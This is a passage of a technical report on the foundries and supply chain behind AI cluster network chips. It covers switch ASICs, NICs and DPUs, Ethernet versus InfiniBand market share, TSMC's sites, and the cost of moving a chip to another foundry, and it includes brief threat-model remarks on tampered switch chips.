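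AMD announced two of its current chips, Salina and Pollara, in October 2024. Salina is a 400-gigabit DPU with 16 Arm processor cores, meant mainly for front-end networks. Pollara is a 400-gigabit NIC for the back-end network that connects accelerators. Like Nvidia's ConnectX chips, it can access GPU memory directly. AMD designed Pollara to support the specifications of the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group that adapts Ethernet for AI and supercomputing.

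Vulcano, which AMD presented in June 2025, doubles the speed to 800 gigabits per second. AMD planned it for 2026 as part of Helios, a rack with 72 GPUs. When Oracle announced a large order of AMD systems in October 2025, it said each GPU could have up to three Vulcano NICs. With three per GPU, a full rack would contain 216 NICs, and each GPU would have 2.4 terabits per second of scale-out bandwidth, compared with 1.6 for Nvidia's Rubin. Each GPU would also depend on three NIC chips that can all access its memory.

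According to coverage of AMD's launches, Salina uses a 5-nanometer process and Vulcano a 3-nanometer one. TSMC very likely makes both, though this is inferred from the fact that AMD gave up its own factories in 2009 and TSMC makes its current high-end processors and GPUs. Pollara's process is harder to determine. It may share circuits with Salina, since AMD introduced them together and both use Pensando's packet-processing design, but that isn't enough to conclude that they use the same process.

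Pollara began shipping in 2025. The table lists Vulcano as planned because AMD's 2025 schedule isn't evidence of deliveries in 2026. Older AMD DPUs related to Salina also reach data centers inside Cisco's Smart Switches, so an operator could have Pensando chips in its network without having bought any AMD servers.

### Intel's infrastructure processing units

Intel calls its DPUs infrastructure processing units (IPUs). Intel and Google jointly developed Mount Evans, Intel's first IPU with a purpose-built main chip, which Intel announced in August 2021. The chip handles 200 gigabits per second and has 16 Arm cores. Mount Morgan, which Intel presented at the Hot Chips conference in August 2025, doubles the bandwidth and has 24 newer Arm cores. It is unclear which Intel sites designed either chip.

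Intel does not make either chip in its own factories. According to coverage of Intel's presentations, TSMC makes Mount Evans on its 7-nanometer process and Mount Morgan on its 5-nanometer process. Both attributions are graded "reported". An operator who chose an Intel IPU expecting Intel to have made it, perhaps in the United States, would get a chip that TSMC made, most likely in Taiwan.

Some earlier Intel IPUs combined a Xeon processor with an FPGA, a chip whose logic the customer can reconfigure after manufacture. Intel fabricated the processors and the main FPGA dies, but the FPGA packages also contained transceiver dies made by TSMC. Intel thus used an outside foundry for high-speed SerDes years before it used one for a complete IPU.

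Intel has some of the world's most advanced factories, and it hasn't explained in any detail why it paid a competitor, TSMC, to make its chips. The timing suggests one reason. Intel's 10-nanometer process had arrived years late, and in July 2020 the company announced a delay to the process after it. TSMC's 7-nanometer process had been in volume production since 2018. A team that needed to deliver a chip to Google on schedule had good reason to choose a process that already worked. Intel also needed its own capacity for processors.

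The availability of ready-made circuits probably mattered too. Mount Evans uses Arm cores, and chip companies normally buy these and many other blocks already adapted to a particular foundry. Suppliers had prepared many blocks for TSMC but far fewer for Intel, which had mostly manufactured its own designs and only launched its current foundry business in March 2021. Using an Intel process could have meant paying to adapt and test several blocks for a single product.

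Intel's experience is evidence that TSMC is hard to avoid. Intel had its own factory, but it also needed a finished process, free capacity and a library of suitable circuits at the same time. A cluster owner who wanted network chips from a foundry other than TSMC would have to persuade a design house to solve the same problems without Intel's advantages.

Intel probably chose TSMC for Mount Morgan several years before presenting it, when Intel's newer processes weren't ready for customers. Reusing a design that already worked at TSMC was also cheaper than starting again. The decision therefore reflects Intel's manufacturing in the early 2020s more than in late 2026, and it isn't evidence that Intel's factories can't make network chips.

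Intel bought Barefoot Networks, a Californian designer of programmable switch chips, in 2019, but stopped developing new generations of Barefoot's Tofino line in early 2023. An operator building an AI cluster can use Intel's IPUs in place of another vendor's DPUs, but has to buy switches with another company's ASICs.

### Astera Labs

Astera Labs, a Californian company, became known for retimers, small chips that restore electrical signals weakened by distance. It now also sells Scorpio switch chips, mainly for scale-up networks. Its chief executive, Jitendra Mohan, expects Scorpio to overtake retimers as its largest source of revenue by the end of 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Astera Labs sees switch chips becoming biggest revenue driver*). Mohan had estimated that the scale-up market could reach $20 billion by 2030, including PCIe, Ethernet and UALink, an open standard for connecting accelerators,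 but excluding proprietary links such as NVLink. Buyers of accelerators that don't use NVLink therefore have another switch supplier. They probably don't gain another foundry, because Astera has no factory of its own and TSMC most likely makes Scorpio, though this is inferred rather than based on a statement about the chip.

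## Which networks do the largest AI clusters run, and which chips do their owners design?

Operators vary in how much they disclose about the chips in the largest clusters, and vendors' product lists don't show which chips those clusters contain. For example, the switch and NIC in xAI's first big cluster are public, while OpenAI names its suppliers but doesn't say which sites use which supplier.

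| Operator and cluster | Scale-out network | Switch chip | NIC or DPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, first Colossus | Ethernet | Nvidia Spectrum-4 | Nvidia BlueField-3 |
| xAI, Colossus 2 | Probably Nvidia Ethernet | Not established | Not established |
| Oracle, Abilene, for OpenAI | Ethernet with MRC | Nvidia or Broadcom, not disclosed | Probably Nvidia ConnectX-8 |
| Microsoft, Fairwater | Ethernet with MRC | Nvidia or Broadcom, not disclosed | Probably Nvidia ConnectX-8 |
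| Microsoft, Azure GB300 cluster | InfiniBand | Nvidia Quantum-X800 | Nvidia ConnectX-8 |
| Meta, several clusters | Mostly Ethernet | Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia | Not established |
| Amazon, Project Rainier | Ethernet with Amazon's own transport | Not established | Amazon Nitro |
| Google, TPU clusters | Google's Jupiter network | Not established | Not established |

The Azure GB300, Amazon and Google entries, the details of Meta's switches, and the descriptions below of these companies' own chips come from what the companies had presented up to 2025, not from a cited document. These details may have changed since then and are worth checking before use.

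### xAI

xAI's first Colossus cluster, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the best documented. NVIDIA (2024) announced that the cluster connected 100,000 Hopper GPUs over Spectrum-X Ethernet, using BlueField-3 SuperNICs and switches with the Spectrum-4 chip. At the time, xAI was doubling the cluster to 200,000 GPUs.

The network has three layers. A Spectrum-4 chip has enough bandwidth for 128 ports at BlueField-3's 400 gigabits per second, so two layers could connect only 128²/2 = 8,192 GPUs. Three layers of *k*-port switches at full bandwidth need 5/*k* switches per GPU, or about 3,900 chips for 100,000 GPUs. xAI may have used fewer by providing less bandwidth in the upper layers.

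Less is known about Colossus 2, the company's newer site. In November 2025, Nvidia's management listed xAI among the companies building very large clusters on Spectrum-X, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026*. The company, now called SpaceXAI, is also one of the first buyers of Spectrum-6. Colossus 2 therefore very probably uses Nvidia's Ethernet, possibly more than one generation of it.

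### Oracle's and Microsoft's sites for OpenAI

OpenAI trains models in data centers that Oracle and Microsoft operate. According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), all of its largest clusters of Nvidia GB200 systems use an Ethernet protocol called MRC (Multipath Reliable Connection). These clusters include Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers. OpenAI developed MRC with Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Intel.

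*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which each 800-gigabit NIC spreads its traffic over eight parallel planes. For each connection, the NIC picks a set of paths, typically 128 to 256, and uses a different one for each packet. It writes the list of switches to visit into the packet's address. Each switch finds its own identifier there, moves the next one to the front, and looks that up in a table the operator filled in when installing the switch. If a packet goes missing, the NIC stops using that path and sends test packets to check whether it still works.

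The switches no longer calculate routes, and the network tolerates failures well. While training a recent model, OpenAI rebooted four upper-layer switches without coordinating with the teams running the jobs.

MRC would also reduce the damage if an attacker altered a switch chip to drop packets, because the NICs would quickly avoid that switch. It would not react if the chip secretly copied packets instead, because no packets would be lost.

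Every MRC data packet also contains the memory address where the receiving NIC should write the data and the key that permits the write. In ordinary RoCE, only the first packet of a write carries the address and key. On an unencrypted MRC network, an altered switch could therefore read both from any single data packet. Whether it could then forge a write would depend on the receiving NIC's other checks.

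NICs from three vendors implement MRC: Nvidia's ConnectX-8, AMD's Pollara and Vulcano, and Broadcom's Thor Ultra. The routing method works on Nvidia's Spectrum-4 and Spectrum-5 switch chips and on Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 in Arista's switches.

OpenAI confirms that it has trained models on Nvidia and Broadcom hardware and thanks Arista for help with deployment. It doesn't disclose which chips are in Abilene and which are in Fairwater. The NICs are probably ConnectX-8, because Araujo and colleagues, describing the start of a job on 75,000 GPUs, explain how that chip finds working paths. The Broadcom hardware is probably Tomahawk 5 in Arista switches. If so, at least some of OpenAI's clusters combine Nvidia NICs with Broadcom switch chips. But Nvidia also lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle as users of Spectrum-X, so Broadcom doesn't supply all the switches.

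Microsoft still uses InfiniBand. In October 2025 it announced an Azure cluster for OpenAI with more than 4,600 GPUs in GB300 systems, connected by Quantum-X800 InfiniBand. The cluster is far smaller than those that use MRC, but its use of InfiniBand means OpenAI's work runs on both kinds of network.

### Meta, Amazon and Google

Meta has bought switch chips from more vendors than any other operator in the table. In 2024 it described two clusters of about 24,000 GPUs each, one on Ethernet and one on InfiniBand, and it trained its largest Llama 3 model on the Ethernet cluster. It has since presented 51.2-terabit switches based on Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, Cisco's G200 and Nvidia's Spectrum-4. It also uses Broadcom's Jericho and Ramon chips in a scheduled fabric. In November 2025 Nvidia's management listed Meta as a Spectrum-X customer, but that doesn't show what share of Meta's network Nvidia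 supplies.

Amazon runs an Ethernet network with its own transport protocol, Scalable Reliable Datagram (SRD), which sends the packets of one transfer over many paths, as MRC does. Project Rainier, the cluster Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, opened in October 2025 with nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 accelerators. Each group of 64 has 12.8 terabits per second of scale-out bandwidth, or 200 gigabits per accelerator, a quarter of what an 800-gigabit NIC provides. Amazon designs its own switches, but it isn't established which chips the current ones contain.

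Google instead connects its TPUs, the accelerators it designs, directly to their neighbors within a large group called a pod. An Ethernet data center network called Jupiter links them to everything else. SiliconANGLE reports that the TPU 8i, introduced in April 2026 for running trained models, connects to Google's other hardware through Jupiter. Earlier versions of Jupiter used switch chips that Google bought from outside vendors.

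### How much of the market is Ethernet?

InfiniBand held more than 80 percent of the market for AI back-end switches when the research firm Dell'Oro Group began tracking it in late 2023, according to ISE Magazine's *Ethernet is Winning the War Against InfiniBand in AI Back-End Networks* (2025). Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026) put Ethernet's share for 2025 at more than two-thirds.

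Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (June 2, 2026) has the latest figure, which puts Ethernet at about two-thirds of data center switch sales in AI clusters in the first quarter of 2026. The share is based on spending on switches, not the number of clusters or accelerators on each kind of network, and it excludes NICs.

In that quarter, Ethernet sales more than doubled and InfiniBand sales more than tripled. If both figures compare with a year earlier, and sales exactly doubled and tripled, a 2-to-1 ratio of Ethernet to InfiniBand sales in early 2026 implies a 3-to-1 ratio in early 2025. Ethernet's share would then have fallen from about 75 to 67 percent. Dell'Oro believes much of the InfiniBand demand came from customers upgrading existing clusters, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that builders of new clusters were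 returning to InfiniBand.

Dell'Oro Group reported that Ethernet extended its lead in the second quarter but gave no percentage. Spending on back-end switches also passed spending on front-end switches for the first time. In the third quarter, Ethernet sales more than doubled again, according to Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026). The headline links this growth to scale-up Ethernet, which was just entering volume production. Until mid-2026, almost all the Ethernet sales were for scale-out and scale-across, so later shares may not be comparable with the two-thirds figure.

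The split between Ethernet and InfiniBand is different when measured in GPUs instead of dollars. Nvidia management said in November 2025 that about as many of its GPUs were attached to Ethernet as to InfiniBand, according to Futurum Group. That comparison may include only GPUs on Nvidia's own networks, and it excludes Amazon's and Google's accelerators, which run on Ethernet.

#### Whose Ethernet switches?

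In each of the first two quarters of 2026, Dell'Oro ranked Celestica first in sales of Ethernet switches for AI back-end networks, followed by Nvidia, Arista and Cisco. The ranking is by switch vendor, so Broadcom isn't in it, although Celestica and Arista both use its chips.

*NVIDIA Quietly Claims Top Spot In The Datacenter Ethernet Switching Market* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Nvidia led data center Ethernet switching for the first time in the first quarter of 2026. Its headline puts that market at $15.4 billion, which is too high. The research firm IDC put the market for all Ethernet switches, including those in offices and campuses, at $15.36 billion, and the data center part at just over $10 billion (Morgan, 2026, *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*). Morgan suspects that higher component prices explain a good part of the growth.

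Dell'Oro and IDC agree that Nvidia is one of the largest sellers of Ethernet switches. A cluster owner who chooses Ethernet over InfiniBand may therefore still buy Nvidia's switch chips, as xAI did for Colossus.

### Why Nvidia's networking revenue doesn't measure InfiniBand

NVIDIA (2026) reported $14.8 billion of data center networking revenue for the quarter ended April 26, 2026, three times the figure for a year earlier and about a fifth of its total data center revenue. The figure includes more than InfiniBand sales, although Nvidia sells nearly all the InfiniBand switches for AI clusters.

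Nvidia's networking revenue also includes NVLink, its scale-up network. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, attributed the growth of networking revenue in the October 2025 quarter to the NVLink fabric in GB200 and GB300 systems, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. These rack systems all contain NVLink switches, whether their owners connect them to other racks by InfiniBand or Ethernet. Networking revenue can therefore rise sharply while InfiniBand sales stay flat. Nvidia's networking products also include Spectrum-X Ethernet and BlueField DPUs.

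The $14.8 billion covers a lot, since it is almost 50% more than the roughly $10 billion that IDC says all vendors together took in for data center Ethernet switches in nearly the same three months. Nvidia doesn't report InfiniBand revenue separately, so InfiniBand's share can't be calculated from its results.

Nvidia has since stopped publishing even the total. According to Sean, the company told investors only that networking grew 18 percent from the April quarter to the July quarter, and that Spectrum-X grew to 2.6 times its level a year earlier. Applying the 18 percent to the last published figure gives about $17.5 billion for the July quarter.

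### Chips the operators design themselves

An operator that designs its own network chip doesn't rely on an outside vendor for the design, but it usually still needs a foundry, and often a design partner to turn its logic into a layout.

#### Amazon's Nitro

Annapurna Labs, an Israeli start-up that Amazon bought in 2015, designs the chips on the Nitro cards. It now also has a large site in Austin, Texas, and Amazon doesn't usually say which site designed a given chip. The product line clearly originated in Israel, but it is less certain that the newest card was designed there.

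Nitro cards secure Amazon's AI servers and also serve as their NICs. They provide the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), a network interface that runs SRD and reads and writes accelerator memory. Amazon uses EFA even with Nvidia GPUs. Its GB200 systems have 28.8 terabits per second of EFA bandwidth for 72 GPUs, or 400 gigabits per second per GPU.

A security team investigating NICs in an Amazon cluster would therefore need to examine Annapurna's designs rather than Nvidia's ConnectX. Annapurna designs both the cards that carry training traffic and the separate cards that protect the server.

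TSMC very probably makes the Nitro chips, since it makes Annapurna's Graviton processors and Trainium accelerators. This is an inference, and the process node isn't established.

#### Microsoft's Azure Boost DPU

Microsoft announced the Azure Boost DPU, its first in-house DPU, in November 2024. It had bought Fungible, a Californian DPU start-up, in January 2023, and the Fungible team very likely contributed to the design. The foundry isn't established, but TSMC is the most likely candidate. This inference is weaker than the one for Nitro because Microsoft has a shorter record of making such chips.

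The Azure Boost DPU handles storage, networking and security for Azure's cloud servers. There is no evidence that it carries training traffic between GPUs in Fairwater, where NICs that support MRC carry that traffic. An altered DPU would threaten stored data and server management more than gradients in transit.

Microsoft also uses the name "Azure Boost" for a wider system that moves some of a server's work onto separate cards. It introduced that system in 2023, before the DPU existed, so a server "with Azure Boost" doesn't necessarily contain the DPU.

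#### Google's NICs

Google has relied on partners for its network interface chips, including Intel for the Mount Evans DPU. In 2024, it introduced the Titanium ML network adapter for servers with Nvidia GPUs. The adapter has a Google product name but contains Nvidia's ConnectX-7.

Google also designed a transport protocol called Falcon, which it released for others to use. Falcon defines how NICs recover lost packets and control congestion, so Google influences how a chip designed by another company behaves, but it doesn't control the masks used to make that chip.

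#### Google's optical circuit switches

An optical circuit switch uses tiny movable mirrors to steer light from one fiber to another. It doesn't convert the light into electrical signals, so it can't read a packet's address. Software sets the mirrors, and the connection stays in place until the software moves them again.

Google joins blocks of TPUs with optical switches it designed itself. In its TPU v4 system, a pod had 4,096 TPUs in 64 blocks, each a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. Each block had 16 outgoing links on each of its six faces, or 96 in total. Google connected each link and its counterpart on the opposite face to the same switch, so the pod needed 96/2 = 48 switches. Each switch took two links from each of the 64 blocks, using 128 of its 136 ports. Google could bypass a broken block or join blocks into systems of different shapes by moving mirrors in the switches.

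Google also uses optical switches in Jupiter, where they replace the top layer of ordinary switches and so reduce the number of switch ASICs in the network.

The optical path has no packet-processing circuits, so it can't contain a trojan that looks for particular data. An attacker who controlled the electronics that move the mirrors could still break links or connect the wrong ones. The mirrors are micromechanical parts, which specialist factories can make with much older processes than a switch ASIC requires. It isn't established which factory makes Google's mirrors.

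Inside a pod, the TPUs themselves forward packets to their neighbors. The routing circuits are on the TPU die, so an inspector can't examine the network separately from the TPU. Anyone who altered the TPU's photomasks could compromise both the calculations and the traffic.

### Marvell's agreement with Google

Marvell will help develop network chips for Google. Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors filed on August 19, disclosed a commercial agreement that the two companies signed on July 29. The agreement covers chips that "attach to the TPU ecosystem", and the filing lists five kinds: AI inference accelerators, storage controllers, network interface controllers, memory interface controllers and near-memory compute. SiliconANGLE reported that the deal would prioritize the network controllers, but the filing does not give them priority over the others.

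On August 18, Marvell also gave Google a warrant to buy up to 58,970,907 Marvell shares at a fixed price of $206.58 each. About 2 percent of those shares become available during the first year. The rest become available in 240 equal parts, one for every $500 million of revenue from the custom chips, through Marvell's fiscal year 2033. To earn the whole warrant, Google and its affiliates would have to buy $120 billion of chips (240 × $500 million), or more than $18 billion a year on average.

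The $120 billion is a ceiling on purchases that the filing describes as discretionary. It covers all the custom products, so it doesn't show how many NICs Google will buy. The warrant does give Google a financial reason to keep buying from Marvell once it has started, but Google also has other design partners. Futurum Group's *Marvell Attaches Across Google's TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* lists Broadcom (through 2031) and MediaTek among Marvell's competitors for this work.

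In 2024, Marvell announced that it had worked with Meta on FBNIC, a custom 5-nanometer network interface chip. Google may similarly define what its chip does while Marvell supplies the SerDes and prepares the layout, but the filing doesn't describe how they divide the work.

The filing also doesn't name a foundry, a process node or a delivery date. TSMC is the default guess for the foundry because Marvell already works with it. That guess is weaker than it is for Marvell's own switch chips, since news reports say Intel will make some network chips for Amazon and Google.

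## Could these chips be made anywhere other than TSMC in Taiwan?

TSMC could make some of these chips in Arizona, where its factory runs a process that several of them use. Moving to another foundry would be much harder. Redesigning a current switch ASIC for one could take so long that the chip's successor would go on sale first. Intel has announced a network chip for Amazon and will reportedly make another for Google, but it is unclear whether either chip exists yet.

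### TSMC's sites in Taiwan

TSMC's six largest wafer-processing factories (fabs), which it calls Gigafabs, are all in Taiwan, according to its *Fab capacity*. TSMC puts their combined 2025 capacity at more than 13 million wafers, about three-quarters of the company's total. TSMC runs each process node at particular sites, so a chip's node suggests where it was made.

| Process | Sites in Taiwan | Sites elsewhere | Network chips that use it, or probably do |
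|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | Taichung | None known | Nvidia Quantum-2, Broadcom Tomahawk 4 |
| N5 and N4 | Tainan | Arizona, since late 2024 | Broadcom Tomahawk 5, Nvidia Spectrum-4, Nvidia's Blackwell NVLink switch |
| N3 | Tainan | Arizona from 2027, Japan from 2028 | Broadcom Tomahawk 6, Cisco G300, Marvell Teralynx T100 |
| N2 | Hsinchu, Kaohsiung | Arizona by the end of the decade | None known |

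The N7 row comes from general coverage of TSMC up to 2025, not from a cited document. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, named the other Taiwanese sites in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

A Quantum-2 switch chip therefore probably comes from Taichung and a Spectrum-4 from Tainan, more than 100 kilometers away. An intruder in one fab would not automatically have access to the other, and a local power failure might stop only one, but a blockade of Taiwan would cut off both. The oldest chips in the table have the fewest alternatives because TSMC has put newer processes, not N7, in its advanced fabs abroad.

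A chip's node is becoming a less reliable guide to where it is made. N3 is in short supply, so TSMC is converting 5-nanometer tools in Tainan to N3 and adding two N3 fabs there. Wei expects one to start volume production in the first half of 2027, and Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) gives the first half of 2028 for the other. Wei also mentioned "flexible capacity support" among N7, N5 and N3 without explaining how it works. It may mean that some wafers go to another fab for part of their processing, so more people would handle them than one would expect from the node alone.

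### What the Arizona fabs make

TSMC's first fab in Phoenix has made chips in high volume on N4 since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). N4 is a refined version of N5, and NIST, the US agency that oversees the government's chip subsidies, lists the fab for both 5 and 4 nanometers. The fab could therefore, in principle, make Tomahawk 5, Spectrum-4 or the Blackwell NVLink switch today. Quality is not an obvious obstacle, since Wei told investors in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that defect density in Arizona was almost equal to Taiwan's.

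No switch ASIC, NIC or DPU has been shown to come from TSMC's Arizona fab. The products that companies have publicly linked to the fab are processors. GeekRadar reports that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026 and that AMD has validated its fifth-generation EPYC server processors there. Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Arizona wafer of Blackwell GPUs in October 2025. The Blackwell NVLink switch uses the same 4NP process as those GPUs, so it may be the easiest network chip to move to Arizona, but the shared process doesn't show that Nvidia has moved it.

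Wafers made in Arizona may also be sent to Taiwan for packaging. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, reported that the Arizona fab's first chips for Apple, Nvidia and AMD went to Taiwan for advanced packaging. TSMC started early construction of its own packaging plant in Arizona only in 2026.

TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025 and is now installing equipment. It expects volume production of N3 chips there in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of its earlier plan, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, which includes a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call. EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* says that once the tools are in place, a fab can need up to a year to qualify its production lines, and that advanced chips go through more than 1,000 steps that engineers have to transfer and check.

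TSMC very likely makes Tomahawk 6 and the G300. If so, every one in use today contains dies made in Taiwan, because TSMC does not yet have N3 production anywhere else. Any Tomahawk 5 die made before late 2024, when the Arizona fab began volume production, also came from Taiwan. Newer Tomahawk 5 dies probably do too, but their origin can no longer be established from the node alone.

TSMC will keep its newest process in Taiwan at first because, Wei said, the engineers who bring a new process into production need to work closely with the research teams there. In 2025, Taiwan's parliament also barred TSMC from exporting its most advanced process and required government approval for its investments abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*. These limits matter less for network chips than for phone processors, because the newest network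 chips use N3, a generation behind N2, which is already in volume production.

TSMC plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that equipment will start to arrive at the third fab, for N2 and A16, in September 2027. Even after TSMC finishes every fab it has announced, only about 30 percent of the company's capacity at 2 nanometers and beyond will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. Wei said in October that the company was also evaluating Texas.

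### Intel's chips for Amazon and Google

In September 2024, Intel and Amazon announced that Intel would produce an "AI fabric chip" for Amazon on its 18A process. In this industry, "fabric" normally means the network that joins accelerators or servers, but the companies didn't say whether the chip was a switch, a NIC or something else. By the grades used for other chips, the foundry and node are confirmed as a plan, but it isn't established that Intel has made even a sample.

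Intel put its 18A process into mass production in Arizona in 2025, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. The first major 18A product was one of Intel's own laptop processors, so this doesn't show that outside customers could use the process easily.

The evidence for Google's chip is weaker. *Marvell Scores Another Win After NVIDIA CEO's Trillion-Dollar Praise* (Saleem, 2026) reports that Marvell will design a network chip for Google's TPUs and that Intel will make it on 18A or a later version, 18AP. The article quotes a social media post by a tipster called Jukan, who cites the research firm Funda AI. The claim therefore comes from one source, and no company has confirmed Intel's role.

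Marvell's August agreement with Google, which BNN Bloomberg's *Marvell gives Google option to buy US$12.2 billion stake* (2026) also covered, supports the part about Marvell but adds little weight to the claim about Intel. Evertiq's *Marvell and Google expand custom silicon partnership* (2026) describes the deal as an expansion, so an outsider could have guessed the two partners without knowing anything about the foundry.

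The claim is still plausible. Saleem's explanation is that TSMC's advanced processes are short of capacity, which TSMC confirms. Google has also reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 (James, 2026, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*). But Funda AI doesn't expect volume production of the network chip until the end of 2027, so at most test versions can exist now, and no cluster depends on the chip.

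Other network chip designers have tested Intel's 18A process. Reuters reported in September 2024 that Broadcom had received test wafers from Intel and concluded that the process wasn't yet ready for high-volume production. In March 2025, Reuters reported that Broadcom and Nvidia were running further tests. Those tests examined how the process behaved and didn't use complete chip designs, so they are weak evidence of whether Intel will ever make a Tomahawk or ConnectX chip.

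If Intel does make the chips for Amazon and Google, those chips will be the clearest exceptions to TSMC's dominance among AI network chips. But each would be a new design made only by Intel, so the buyer would still depend on a single foundry.

### Samsung

Samsung is the only company besides TSMC and Intel that offers comparably advanced processes to outside customers. It isn't established that Samsung makes any leading-edge switch ASIC, NIC or DPU today.

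Samsung can manufacture the kinds of circuits that a network chip needs. In 2017 it announced that it had completed the design of a network processor on its 14-nanometer process, with SerDes from Rambus and help from the design firm eSilicon. It also makes Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, which has SerDes on its die. These examples don't show whether Samsung can match the yield, speed and power of TSMC's N3.

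According to SemiWiki, an industry site, TSMC's N3 process has no competition among foundries that serve outside customers. Samsung also sells a 3-nanometer process, so this is a judgment about which process customers choose. A designer who chose Samsung could have chips made in South Korea, where Samsung has its main advanced fabs, and perhaps later at the plant it has been building in Taylor, Texas.

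### Why moving a design takes years

Wei told investors in January that a customer needs two to three years to make full use of an advanced process, then another one to two years to increase production of the finished product. In July he put the total at about five years (TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). He was answering questions about Samsung and Intel, and he has an interest in customers believing that leaving is hard. But the work involved suggests that he is broadly right about a customer starting from nothing.

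Moving a chip to another foundry requires a new layout, though much of the readable hardware code can stay the same. Each process has its own design rules for the widths, spacings and shapes of everything on the chip, and the new foundry's standard cells differ in size and speed. Software has to place and wire the whole chip again, and engineers then have to fix every path on which a signal arrives too late.

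18A also requires a different power layout, because it brings power to the transistors through wires on the back of the wafer, while N3 runs power and signal wires together on the front. An N3 layout therefore can't simply be redrawn with slightly different dimensions. The metal on the back would make a finished chip harder to inspect for tampering, because it blocks infrared light that could otherwise pass through the silicon. TSMC's A16 process has the same drawback.

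SerDes are usually harder to move to another foundry than ordinary logic because they depend closely on one foundry's transistors, and the 200-gigabit lanes on current switch ASICs leave little margin for error. The designer has to rebuild the SerDes or license a version already proven on the new process, which may not exist yet. Reuters reported in March 2025 that qualification of essential licensed circuits for Intel's 18A process had slipped by six months, so designers who relied on them would have to wait until at least mid-2026.

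Moving a switch chip to another foundry can make it larger, because each foundry offers its own memory cells and the new ones may take up more space in the packet memory. Apple's A9 phone processor of 2015, which both Samsung and TSMC made, shows the effect. The TSMC version measured about 104.5 square millimeters and the Samsung version 96, a difference of 9 percent. That increase is manageable for a phone chip, but if a single-die switch ASIC already fills 95 percent of the largest area that lithography machines can expose, 9 percent more would put it over the limit. The designer would then have to remove functions or split the chip into chiplets.

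The next step is to make test chips, which contain samples of the new SerDes and memory. An advanced wafer takes months to pass through a fab, so a mistake that shows up only in silicon can delay the product by a large part of a year. After that, the foundry or a mask shop makes a complete new set of masks for the product. The chip then goes through qualification. One standard test runs sample chips at high temperature and voltage for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Switch makers and cloud companies then test the chip in their own equipment before ordering it in volume.

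If a designer began switching foundries now and needed three to five years, volume production would start between late 2029 and late 2031. Broadcom plans to have Tomahawk 7 on the market in 2027, so a Tomahawk 6 from another foundry would arrive at least two years after its successor. A designer is therefore more likely to change foundries with a new generation than with an existing chip.

Some companies have moved faster. Qualcomm launched its Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 phone processor on a Samsung process in late 2021 and an improved version on a TSMC process about six months later. The work must have begun well before the first launch, but it probably took much less than five years. Qualcomm had already designed chips for both foundries and sold them in very large numbers. Nvidia has some of the same advantages because it has also used both.

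Moving a chip from one TSMC fab to another avoids most of this. The design rules, cells and SerDes stay the same, and TSMC runs its Gigafabs under a common management system partly to make requalification cheaper. The customer still has to qualify its chip on the new line. TSMC doesn't disclose how long it takes to transfer a process between fabs, but it claims the transfer was 20 percent faster for its newest process than for N3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*.

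#### What it might cost

No network chip designer has published the cost of changing foundry. A widely quoted estimate from the consulting firm International Business Strategies is that a complete 5-nanometer design costs about $540 million, including architecture, verification and software. A designer changing foundry would reuse much of that work. Industry estimates for a set of masks on the newest processes are in the tens of millions of dollars.

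If moving a chip's production costs $200 million and the owner of a cluster with 131,072 accelerators and 3,072 Tomahawk 6 chips pays the full amount, each switch chip would cost about $65,000 more. Moving an 800-gigabit NIC at the same cost would add about $1,500 per card, since the cluster needs one for every accelerator. Moving a NIC could cost less, because chips like Broadcom's Thor Ultra are much simpler than a switch ASIC. The NIC is also the more useful chip to move for an owner mainly worried about model weights.

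Manufacturing capacity is a smaller obstacle than these design costs. A 12-inch wafer holds about 65 dies of 8 square centimeters. If 45 percent of them work, the core dies for all 3,072 switch chips take roughly 105 wafers. A Gigafab produces more than 100,000 wafers a month, according to SemiWiki, so a foundry could easily fit in the switch chips for a huge cluster. Because the volume is so small, an owner who fears an interruption in Taiwan could instead store enough switches and NICs for several years of repairs, probably for much less than a second design would cost.

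### What a second foundry would protect against

Whether a second foundry reduces risk depends on whether the harm requires altering every chip in a cluster or only some of them. If each foundry has an independent 1 percent chance of harboring someone who alters a particular chip, a cluster that gets half its chips from each of two foundries has a 0.01 percent chance that every chip is altered and a 1.99 percent chance that at least some are. With one foundry, both chances are 1 percent.

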